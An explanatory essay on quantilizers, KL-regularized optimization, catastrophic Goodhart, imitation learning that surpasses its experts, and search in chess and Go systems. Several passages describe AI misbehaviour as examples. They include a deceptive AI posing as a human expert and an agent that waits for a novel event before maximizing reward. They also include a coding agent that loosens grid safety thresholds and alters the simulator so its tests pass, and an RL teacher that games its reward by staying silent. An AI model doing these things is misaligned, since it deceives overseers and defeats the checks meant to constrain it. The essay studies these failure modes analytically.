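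Separate caps do work if the total harm is the sum of the harm from each decision. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, Vanessa Kosoy's extension of quantilizers to a standard model of step-by-step decisions, relies on an assumption of this kind. Under that assumption, Kosoy found an efficient algorithm for computing the best policy. But the assumption excludes the case in Taylor's example, where trades that are harmless individually form a dangerous pattern.

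Retraining also multiplies the factors. Suppose each round of expert iteration keeps the top tenth of the policy's outputs and trains the network to imitate them perfectly. Each round can make an output at most 10 times as likely, so 12 rounds can make it up to 10¹² times as likely.

### Whether the trusted distribution deserves trust

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn considers where a trusted distribution could come from. A natural source is a language model trained on human text and prompted to continue the words of a good person explaining how they will do the task. A single sample should be about as safe and capable as a random good person. Jermyn thinks such a model is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry.

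A developer who wants more can prompt the model to write as an extremely capable author or take the best of many samples. The model might then write as a biologist more brilliant than any alive, a real biologist at their best, or a deceptive AI posing as a human biologist. Suppose the model writes as the deceptive AI with probability one in a million, and the deceptive AI's answers always get the top score. Picking the best of 1,000 samples would then select one of its answers about once in 1,000 tries. The good record of real biologists doesn't prevent this, because the risk depends on the probability the model assigns to each possible author, including ones who aren't real biologists.

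One reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems with no generative model behind them, not safer than the model itself. The reader also thought that an unsafe training distribution was a bigger problem than the trade-off between power and safety. Jermyn also objects that sampling takes a lot of computation for the little optimization it provides, so the money might be better spent on a larger model. The reader suggested training a second model on the selected outputs, which would avoid drawing all the samples each time.

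Taylor raised another problem that appears even at human level. Suppose a person and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI can't solve them the way the person does. If the AI tries to predict how the person would fill in the grid, it will usually make mistakes, so a quantilizer built on its predictions will usually fail unless q is tiny. A looser limit would let the AI use its own method, but then the person's behaviour gives no assurance about what that method involves. This is harmless in Sudoku, but an AI that ran a company by its own methods might take steps that no manager would.

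### Limiting the average instead of the maximum

Developers who train language models usually penalize the KL divergence from the base model instead of capping how much more likely each output can become. KL is an average, so a policy can make some outputs far more likely while keeping the overall divergence small. Suppose a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance under the base model, and the policy's KL divergence is limited to 10 nats. A cap of the same size on every output would prevent any output from becoming more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely, which would keep the disaster's probability below one in 45,000. The KL limit would allow the policy to cause the disaster slightly more than half the time.

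*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that a KL limit can be weaker still. The paper writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and considers how quickly very large errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability of a value above t falls roughly exponentially or faster as t grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, it falls more slowly than any exponential, and a single extreme value can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

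If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the base model arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the base model scores above t with probability 1/t³. Another policy behaves the same way except that it scores above t with probability 10/t, which adds at least 10 to its average score. At t = 1,000, it scores above t once in 100 times, and the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it does so once in 100,000 times, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. If the base model instead has a light tail of e⁻ᵗ, the divergence is close to 10 nats in both cases.

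Such a policy acts like the base model nearly all the time, so its true value V is hardly higher than the base model's unless V is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The name overstates their result, which is that optimization can fail to increase true value, not that it does harm.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit, provided that there is no limit to how good an output can be. They found the same contrast between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors for an agent that picks at random among outputs above a threshold, much as a quantilizer does. When the error has a much heavier tail than the true value, an extreme score is nearly always due to an extreme error. A quantilizer with a very small q could therefore lose its benefits while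 its worst-case harm keeps growing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, also proved that the effect of optimizing a measure depends critically on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal.

Whether a proxy's errors are independent of true quality matters as much as how heavy the errors' tails are. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality is normally distributed and the proxy is correct on average at every level of quality. The proxy measures unusually good and unusually bad answers perfectly, but its random error on answers near the middle has twice the spread of true quality. All the errors are light-tailed, but the very highest scores still nearly always go to middling answers with large positive errors. Selecting strictly enough for high scores therefore brings average quality back to that of the base model.

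To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined open reward models, which are networks that predict human ratings. The scores of 16,000 texts from a chat model were approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one they found 1% of the time would be more than 13 nats from the base model and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. These reward models therefore appear to be light-tailed. But Gao and colleagues had measured overoptimization in language models, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on quality, but other reward models may also have heavier tails.

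This form of catastrophic Goodhart can't occur when the score is bounded, as it is with a verifier that gives only 1 or 0. But bounding a score can create new errors. For example, a trading agent whose reward has a maximum and a minimum has no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond those limits.

Another remedy is to measure distance differently. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence that gives more weight to large ratios. It proves that a fixed limit on this divergence keeps the proxy reward finite for a class of heavy tails, though the class doesn't include power laws such as 1/t³. In its experiments, the proxy stayed closer to the true reward than it did with KL. Hsu and colleagues instead adjust how cautious the selection is for each prompt. Their scores are bounded,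 so they use "heavy tail" to mean that many answers score near the maximum, and they select less aggressively when that happens. This did better than any fixed rule across tests of mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preference.

### Staying close to an uncertain imitator

A better measure of distance helps only if the base model is safe. Cohen and colleagues consider a base model that imitates people the designers trust. An agent can stay close to this imitator while being far from the people themselves. Suppose a person never presses a certain button, but the imitator's uncertainty about this leads it to press the button one time in 200. An agent that copies the imitator exactly is 0 nats from the imitator but infinitely far from the person.

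A careful imitator has to be unsure in this way, especially in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves and halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its program. For any simple event that has never happened, each hypothesis about the person has a counterpart that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts that the person will maximize the proxy reward. No evidence from before the event can distinguish the two, so if the second program is 100 bits longer, its weight stays at 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the first one's until the event happens.

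An agent can therefore wait for the event and then start maximizing, and it will stay within 100 bits (about 69 nats) of the imitator however long it continues. This holds even if the people in the training data would never have behaved like that. More data helps very little, because there will always be some simple event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

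A quantilizer's cap can also fail to prevent this. In the same example, nothing the maximizing agent does is more than 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as it is under the imitator, so a quantilizer with q = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ could behave the same way. A strict enough limit of either kind would prevent this behavior, but it might also prevent the agent from doing anything superhuman.

Real language models are not Solomonoff inductors, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether something similar happens in practice. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The agent started from the language model Mixtral, which also wrote the student's lines, and it received more reward when another program scored the student's replies as more positive. Its total KL allowance for each conversation was 10 or 20 nats.

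With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. When it was silent as the teacher, the student was silent too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward every time. Starting the silence used many of the 20 nats, but continuing it took very few, because the base model then predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations looks like this, so the agent was probably much further from human teachers than from the model of them. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

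The allowance looks tiny per token, at less than 0.08 nats for each of the 256 tokens (words or parts of words) in a conversation, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total instead. Their experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little. It also didn't test their claim that reward-maximizing behaviour is simple to describe, because silence is simple to describe however much reward it earns.

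As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the agent close to the cautious imitator from Cohen's earlier work with Hutter and Nanda, which underestimates the probability of each action and asks for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, this imitator never makes an action more likely than the person does, so any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the person. Such a policy would never do something the person would never do, but it could do something half the time that the person would do once in a billion times. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at a practical scale. Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying close to people may limit a superhuman system, and describe their approach as a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

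### Objectives that judge outcomes

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider what happens when a capable agent isn't constrained to familiar behaviour. They distinguish consequentialist objectives, which depend only on outcomes, from deontological ones, which depend on the actions themselves. Imitation is deontological because it scores an action by whether a person would have taken it. A reward for curing cancer is consequentialist, and designers can specify it without knowing how to cure cancer.

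Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing random behaviour with random goals. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot whose goal is to maximize the output of an untrained network would rearrange the world and probably leave little of value. They call performance catastrophic if its value is below a threshold v, which lies somewhere between the values of these two outcomes.

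Their main theorem concerns how much information about the true objective the proxy has to contain. Unless it contains at least the following amount, an agent that maximizes it perfectly will fall below the threshold on average:

(1/p) × KL(v ‖ b)

Here b is close to zero, slightly above the best that an agent can expect to achieve with a random goal. KL(v ‖ b) is the divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that lands heads with probability b, and it grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The number p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome. The designer has to identify roughly 1/p safe outcomes, because nobody knows in advance which ones the agent will be able to reach.

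Marklund and colleagues prove a toy version of this. Suppose one outcome in a million is safe, one in a billion is attainable, and the outcomes are sorted at random into a billion boxes. The environment opens one box, and the agent takes the outcome in it that the proxy ranks highest. The designer doesn't know which box will open, so the top-ranked outcome must be safe in half of the boxes for the agent to be safe half the time. This takes about 9 bits per box, or 1.1 gigabytes for all of them. Random behaviour is safer than a random goal in this toy world because Marklund and colleagues assume that safe policies are more common than safe outcomes.

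A gigabyte is not much data by the standards of machine learning, but Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to need far more. They suggest that the designer of a coding agent that maintains a company's software might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes, each of which might take terabytes to describe. An agent that manages software for a power grid could reduce the number of reported outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, and alter the simulator so that its code still passed the tests. The designer could fix either problem after discovering it, but couldn't list every such problem in advance.

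These enormous figures depend on strong assumptions. The theorem treats the values of different outcomes as independent, so an agent that learns a blackout in one city is bad learns nothing about a blackout in the next. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes form clusters, and the agent generalizes perfectly within each cluster but not at all between them. They argue that 1/p stays just as large if the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable. But an agent can usually find some way to reach a broad cluster such as "the power stays on". If it could reach some cluster nine times out of ten, 1/p would be only 1.1, and with the toy numbers the theorem would require about 10 bits. The theorem would then no longer give a reason for alarm, though it wouldn't show that 10 bits are enough.

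The theorem also assumes that what people value is independent of what is attainable, although much of what people value is close to the way the world already is. It also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, so it doesn't cover continuing feedback, which Marklund and colleagues suggest could reduce the danger. They have identified a way that great competence leads to disaster, but how closely the real world resembles their model is still an open question.

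They also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. An agent starts from a distribution of harmless but uninformed policies and maximizes λ times the proxy reward minus its KL divergence from that distribution, so λ sets the optimization pressure. However little information the designer can provide, there is some proxy and some λ above zero with which the agent does better than the starting distribution, as long as some of the starting policies have a chance of being better than others. A little pressure can help because, for a very small λ, the average true reward changes by approximately λ times the covariance between the proxy and true rewards across the starting policies, so it rises if the two are positively correlated. The theorem doesn't specify how large the improvement is or how to find the right λ.

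### How far the safe range extends

Marklund and colleagues start from something like a random network, which is very easy to improve on. But the covariance argument also works when the starting point is an imitator of people. If a proxy tends to agree with true quality on the things people already do, selecting a little by that proxy produces better results than the average demonstrator. Best-of-16 would do this at no more than 16 times the imitator's risk. When the demonstrators are all about equally good, this is superhuman by the easiest standard.

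How far a developer can safely go beyond that depends on how often the imitator produces the desired result and how often it produces something that only looks like it, and the theorems don't give either rate. Suppose an imitator solves a problem correctly once in 1,000 attempts and produces a wrong answer that passes the checker once in 100,000. A developer who samples until an answer passes will get a correct one 99% of the time. On a harder problem, which the imitator solves only once in ten million attempts, 99% of the answers that pass will be wrong if wrong answers pass as often as before. A better imitator or a checker that passes fewer wrong answers would improve these odds. Taking fewer samples would not, because it reduces the chances of finding a correct answer and a passing wrong one in the same proportion.

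## Imitators that surpass the people they learn from

An imitator's risks stay close to those of the people it copies, so it matters how capable it can become before anyone selects its outputs by score. Some imitators outperform their experts without a reward, a checker or a search through possible actions, although the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) gives the usual view that an imitation learner is not in general meant to do so.

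### Chess learned from weak players

Zhang and colleagues trained their three chess networks on games from Lichess, a free chess site, using only players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each network learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The networks were given neither a board nor the rules, and they lost a game if they failed five times in a row to produce a legal move. The researchers rated each network by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels of strength.

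The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. A player with a 500-point rating advantage can expect to score about 95%, so the first network was far stronger than anyone it had learned from. The third network did not get past 1500.

These results depended on temperature (τ), a setting that controls how a model turns its probabilities into choices. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1, the network plays each move as often as it predicts the players would. As τ approaches zero, it always plays the move it predicts as most likely. The networks surpassed the players they learned from only at low temperatures, and the ratings of about 1500 are for τ = 0.001.

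### Why the most common move can be better

Suppose two players face a position with one good move. The first plays it 45% of the time and otherwise plays a move that loses the queen. The second also plays it 45% of the time but otherwise plays a move that loses a rook. A network trained equally on both will give the good move a probability of 45% and each blunder 27.5%. At a temperature of τ = 1, the network plays the good move only as often as each player does. At τ = 0.5, it plays the good move 57% of the time, and at τ = 0.1 about 99%. Lowering the temperature of a network trained on either player alone would make it play worse, because each player's most frequent move is a blunder.

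More voters help as long as they make their mistakes independently. If each player picks the better of two moves 60% of the time, a majority of three players is right 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 players is right 98% of the time. But if both players in the first example tended to lose the queen, the network would give that blunder a probability of 55%. At τ = 0.1, it would play the good move only 12% of the time.

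Zhang and colleagues proved that an imitator at temperature τ = 1 can't beat the best expert in its data if all the experts are equally represented in every situation. Its average result is then the average of theirs. At a low enough temperature, it beats the best expert exactly when always making the most common choice would. This can happen even with a single expert, if the expert's mistakes are random.

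In the chess games, most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature τ from 1 to 0.001 raised the network's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

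It may also explain why the third network didn't improve on its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 isn't like a noisy player rated 2000. Stronger players agree more often, and they may make the same mistakes. The researchers found that moves varied least in the games of players rated up to 1500, but they could measure this only in positions that had occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game. Another possibility is that a small network playing without a board can't get much beyond 1500 whatever it learns from, since the other two networks stopped there too.

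In a later experiment, Abreu and colleagues controlled the experts' mistakes. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places and gave each of 100 simulated experts the correct version of only 20% of them. The experts' false beliefs were random, so about 20 experts would agree on the right answer to a question while the other 80 were spread across different wrong answers. A language model trained on the experts' writing got more than 80% of the facts right at low temperature. At temperature τ = 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

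### People who write about what they know

People's mistakes are often not independent, because many people share the same misconceptions. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) lists five ways an imitator can outperform the people it imitates. The first is averaging out noise, and the second is specialization. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer to each question will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist.

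Suppose the hydrologist answers 90% of questions about water correctly and 30% of questions about insects, and the entomologist does the reverse. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, each averages 60%. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, an imitator gets 84% right without lowering the temperature below τ = 1. If both write equally about everything, it gets 60%, the same as either person. If each writes only 10% of the text in their own field, it gets 36%, which is worse than either person.

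Abreu and colleagues proved that with two experts, specialization requires this link between knowing more about a subject and writing more about it. In their experiments, each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but with enough experts the model came close to perfect accuracy. It did better the more closely the experts kept to their own subjects. Cunningham points out that on topics such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, the people who write the most may know the least.

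### Combining what different people know

An imitator may also be able to answer a question that nobody who supplied its data could answer. In Cunningham's mathematical model, each question is a list of features, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of them. People learn about the weights from answers they have seen and then write down some answers, which a computer learns from. If it learns from one person, the computer gives the same answers as that person when they record everything they have seen, and does worse than them when they leave some of it out. If it learns from two people who have seen different things, it can do better than either.

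The same arithmetic applies to a farming example. Two farmers both know that a field yields 8 tonnes of wheat with irrigation and fertilizer. One also knows that it yields 4 tonnes with only fertilizer, and the other that it yields 6 tonnes with only irrigation. Neither farmer can work out the yield without any treatment. An imitator trained on both farmers' records can calculate it as 4 + 6 − 8 = 2 tonnes, as long as the effects of irrigation and fertilizer add up.

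The model builds in that assumption, but a real network has to learn how facts fit together. To test this, Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required two facts known to different experts. An example of this kind of question would be which river runs through a person's birthplace, when one expert knows the birthplace and another knows the river. Their model had learned nearly all the individual facts, and its training included 80,000 combined questions that a single expert could answer. It still got only 34% of the new combinations right, compared with 20% for a simple statistical shortcut. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. Writing down the birthplace splits the question into two simpler ones, each of which some expert can answer.

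Cunningham gives suggestive examples from real language models. Catalan made up only about 0.02% of GPT-3's training text, yet the model could answer questions in Catalan fairly well, probably including some that no Catalan speaker could answer. Language models can also write a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular episode of a television show. People could have combined these abilities by hiring a translator or asking a poet to watch the show, so the examples are better evidence that models have useful breadth than that they discover new things.

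### Learning from the world instead of from people

Some training data records events that people observed but couldn't have predicted, as in Yudkowsky's example of the scientist reading an instrument. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, makes the same argument with the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of Mars's positions. Cunningham includes a similar case under his fourth heading, priors (assumptions about which patterns are likely). He adds that the wording of the request would matter. A model asked where Venus will be on a given date might give the answer of a contemporary scientist, while a model asked to continue a record of where Venus "was observed to be" might give a better one.

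Predicting text is the most familiar case. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, had 60 people guess the next token in passages from the web. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even a network with 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards, beat every participant. Seven people who made more than 500 guesses each still scored about average. The gap was much smaller for tokens that were whole words, so part of the models' advantage may come from familiarity with how the text was divided into tokens.

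Nobody had demonstrated this skill to the networks, which learned it from the text people wrote, not from people's guesses about what came next. Being better at predicting text doesn't mean being better at writing it. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that the result may reflect how much general knowledge the models store, and that good predictors may still be poor planners.

Hurricane forecasting is a more useful test, because forecasts can be checked against what the storm did. Google DeepMind's hurricane model learns from historical records. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns too subtle for a person to extract unaided. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepMind's model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms in 2025 slightly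 better than the Center's official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, 2026) reported that by 6 September 2026, the model was beating that year's official five-day forecasts by as much as 30%.

Official forecasters are harder to beat than individual experts because they compare many computer models and apply their own judgement, and since 2025 they have used AI models too. The National Weather Service still advises the public to follow the official forecast, saying it is more accurate and consistent than any single model over many storms. That is a fair point about the long record, but in two seasons the network predicted storm paths better than the official forecasts at most of the time ranges that forecasters cover.

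The network gets this good without choosing any actions. Training optimizes its internal settings to reduce forecasting error, but its forecasts can't change the weather, so it can't use them to game its score the way a cleaning robot can by covering its camera. This protection is weaker for predictions that people act on. For example, a forecast that a bank will collapse can help cause the collapse.

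The score can still leave out things that people want. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) describes how DeepMind's FGN weather model learns from a score called CRPS, calculated separately at each location. CRPS is the average distance of the forecasts from the actual result, minus half the average distance between pairs of forecasts, including each forecast paired with itself. Lower is better. If the wind reaches 30 knots, forecasts of 20 and 40 score 10 − 5 = 5, while two forecasts of 40 score 10 − 0 = 10. The score rewards a realistic spread of forecasts at each location, but it doesn't directly check whether the locations together form a realistic storm.

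Other scores cause more obvious problems. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, and will bring winds of 100 knots to the town it hits and 20 knots to the other. A single forecast that minimizes the average squared error will predict 60 knots for both towns, which is far too low for the one that is hit. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI weather models tend to dramatically underestimate the intensity of tropical cyclones, even when they predict the storms' paths well. A simple correction made one of these models competitive with the best available intensity forecasts.

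Accuracy scores also don't measure how much a forecast changes from one run to the next, which matters to officials deciding whether to evacuate a town. Local 10 reported that for Hurricane Lowell in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors overall, but its predicted path shifted back and forth much more than the official one. These gaps between the proxy and the true objective make the forecasts less useful, but they don't lead the model to interfere with anyone.

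### Whether low temperature is a form of optimization

Low temperature does maximize the model's own estimate of how likely a choice is. Zhang and colleagues compare it to a common practice in reinforcement learning, where a system tries varied actions while learning and then always takes the one it rates highest. It can count as strong optimization by the measures used for other methods. If the most likely move has a probability of 45% and the network always plays it, the KL divergence from play at τ = 1 is 0.8 nats per move, or 32 nats over 40 moves. The resulting game is about 74 trillion times as likely as it was at τ = 1, so a quantilizer's guarantee with that factor would be useless.

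Low temperature, however, protects the network in a different way, by making rare actions even rarer. A move that people would play once in a million times will practically never appear. Low temperature therefore rules out both the disastrous and the brilliant moves that people rarely make, whereas best-of-n sampling can pick out an action that people almost never take if it scores well. But this protection applies only to individual choices. A series of common choices can still lead to a situation that the training data doesn't cover, where the imitator predicts poorly and each mistake makes the next more likely. Cunningham mentions this as a known weakness of imitation.

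The method also uses popularity as a proxy for quality. This proxy fails when most people share a misconception, and someone could exploit it by flooding the internet with false text. But the network gains nothing by finding a loophole, since neither its training nor its sampling rewards it for the result of a game or the approval of a judge. Repeating the process would also add little optimization pressure. A network retrained on its own low-temperature moves would play the same moves, because there would be no disagreement left to average out. In expert iteration, by contrast, each round of search can find better moves than the policy already plays.

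The same idea has uses outside chess. Lowering the sampling temperature improved several language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, and methods that apply the idea to whole answers can match reinforcement learning on some reasoning tasks.

Cunningham's fifth route, tacit knowledge, does bring back a proxy that a system can exploit. People can often recognize a persuasive text or an attractive picture without being able to make one. A model that has learned their judgements can search for whatever it predicts they will rate most highly. Cunningham cites a summarizing model trained on human ratings, whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time. The model improves on human work by optimizing a prediction of approval, so overoptimization is a risk again. This method still relies on human judgements, but it no longer imitates what people do.

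Zhang and colleagues mention another borderline case, in which a network learns from sequences of actions labelled with the scores they achieved. A user then asks it for actions that score higher than any in its training data, and it can sometimes produce them. The network has only learned to predict, but the request makes the score a target again, and the quality of the result depends on what the score measures.

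### How far beyond people these methods reach

A model can outperform the people it imitates without any search or reward. The size of the gain depends on how much their mistakes differ and on whether they write about what they know. In chess, a network trained on games by players rated 1000 reached about 1500, the rating Lichess gives to new players. There is no evidence that a network trained the same way on grandmasters' games would play much better than they do. Networks that imitate chess engines reach much higher ratings, but only because the engines have already done the searching.

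An imitator's greatest advantage over the best individual is breadth, because nobody can study every subject. The imitator trained on the hydrologist and the entomologist scored 84%, while each of them averaged 60%. Someone who took each question to the right expert would still have done better, scoring 90%. Within one field, pooling many people's work may even hide the best of it, because a low temperature favours what most people would do over what only the leading expert would do.

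Going beyond everything people know is much harder. Cunningham's strictest definition of superhuman compares the computer's answer to each question with the best human answer. He thinks imitators can easily meet the weaker definitions by reducing noise and combining specialists' knowledge, but need interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge to meet the strictest one. He found little clear evidence of superhuman performance when he wrote, partly because many tests treat human answers as correct, so a machine that gave a better answer would lose marks.

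Hurricane tracks don't have that problem, and on this narrow task DeepMind's model has surpassed both the official forecasters and the physics-based models that embody much of what people know about storms. It is superhuman by a demanding standard, and it doesn't search over actions. But predicting tracks this well is still far from inventing meteorology. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges in a note that language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies have failed to apply Newton's mechanics, so a network can learn to predict without finding a law it could use elsewhere.

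The other routes offer even less evidence of discovery. Zhang and colleagues warn that averaging out errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts, and Abreu and colleagues' account doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. Learning from the world could in principle go further, but it needs records of what happened, like those kept on hurricanes for decades. No such records exist for the effects of a drug that nobody has made, so a person or a system has to decide what to try next. That decision is easiest to automate where each trial takes little time or money, as in board games.

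## Game-playing systems

A program can play millions of games of chess or Go against itself, and the rules determine who won each one. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go this way, and AlphaZero (2018) learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Neither studied any human games, and both became far stronger than any human player. They show what optimization can add when designers can state exactly what they want.

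### One cycle of AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network predicts two things from a position. Its policy gives each legal move a probability, and its value estimates who will win. Both predictions are useless at first because the network starts with random weights. They improve through expert iteration, a cycle Anthony and colleagues described in 2017. AlphaGo Zero used essentially the same cycle for Go later that year.

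Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, explains the steps using a small chess system built on AlphaZero's design. Before each move, the program runs a tree search from the current position. At every position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of:

Q + 1.5 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the probability the network gave the move, N is how many times the search has visited the position, and n is how many times it has tried the move. When the search reaches a new position, the program uses the network's estimate of the position's value instead of playing out the game.

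Suppose the network gives a probability of 60% to a move that wins a pawn and 10% to a quieter move. After 100 visits, the search has tried the pawn move 80 times and found a strong reply to it, so its average is only 0.1. It has tried the quiet move five times, with an average of 0.3. The formula gives about 0.21 for the pawn move and 0.55 for the quiet move, so the search tries the quiet move next. If the good results continue, the quiet move will end up with most of the visits, even though the network gave it a probability of only 10%.

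The program plays whole games against itself in this way. The network then learns to predict, for every position searched, the share of visits each move received and the final result of the game. Braun's system played 3.25 million games and ran about 100 billion simulated steps of search in two and a half days, on a single computer with eight graphics processors.

Copying the share of visits a search gives each move works better than copying only the move it chooses. Anthony and colleagues trained a network each way, and the two were about equally good at predicting the search's chosen move. But the network trained on the shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, because it had also learned which alternatives were nearly as good. After further training, the network alone won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied.

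Anthony and colleagues point out that progress in each round depends on how much the search improves on the current network and how much of that improvement the next network learns. If the search found nothing better than the current network's own choices, the next network would only learn to imitate the current one.

### What search adds

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimated the rating of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, with different amounts of search. Without search, KataGo's network had a rating of about 2738, the level of a weak professional. Eight simulations per move raised this to about 3063, enough to place it among the top 500 players in the world. Above 128 simulations it was superhuman, and with 512 its rating was about 4500, compared with 3845 for the best human player at the time.

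These figures are rough because the researchers got them by chaining matches between programs. The link to human ratings comes from another program, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. The chain also assumes that a program that beats a strong player will beat everyone that player beats, and the same researchers showed that this assumption can fail.

Braun's chess system had a rating of 1,658 without search. Its rating rose to 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000, which took an estimated five seconds or less. Each tenfold increase helped less than the one before, but the last still added 137 points. The system searched at most 800 positions per move in training, so it benefited from far more search than it was trained with.

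Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, made a similar comparison for AlphaZero and for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on it. The gains from search were large in every case:

| System | Network alone | With search | Searches per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo (Go) | 2738 | 4500 | 512 |
| Braun's system (chess) | 1658 | 3251 | 100,000 |
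| AlphaZero (chess) | 1777 | 2470 | 400 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2292 | 2858 | 400 |

Only the last two rows use the same rating scale, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. It does show that the same network can play at very different levels depending on how much it searches. The best chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) cites computer ratings from April 2026 of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela.

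### Grandmaster play without search

Some chess networks play very well without looking ahead. Ruoss and colleagues trained one that reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest chance, without working through the opponent's replies. Leela's BT4 network can also choose a move in a single pass, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as grandmaster level.

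These networks got their skill from searches that other programs had already done, not from imitating people. Ruoss and colleagues took positions from 10 million human games, had Stockfish 16 search each legal move for 50 milliseconds, and trained the network to predict Stockfish's estimates rather than the human moves. The searches would have taken about 24 years on one processor. The network was still weaker than Stockfish, with a rating of 2299 against other programs on Lichess, compared with 2713 for Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move.

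BT4 comes from the AlphaZero cycle, which uses search during training. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, give figures for a related network that also picks its move in one pass and plays slightly better than Ruoss's. They trained it on 500 million games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself, searching about 600 positions before each move. At roughly 200 moves per game, that is about 60 trillion positions searched. The finished network can pick a move without searching because so much search went into its training examples.

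Networks that learn from strong human players do much worse. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses Maia, a family of chess networks that imitate Lichess players of different ratings. The versions trained on weak players appear to outplay them at low temperature, as Zhang and colleagues' networks did. But the version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 is clearly weaker than they are, except in the fastest games. Go networks trained to imitate humans had reached at most the middle expert ranks online, even when they learned from masters' games.

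A likely reason is that strong players look ahead. Their moves depend on calculations that don't appear in the game record, and a network that picks a move in one pass has to estimate their results. This adds to the evidence that averaging out mistakes works best when the players are weak.

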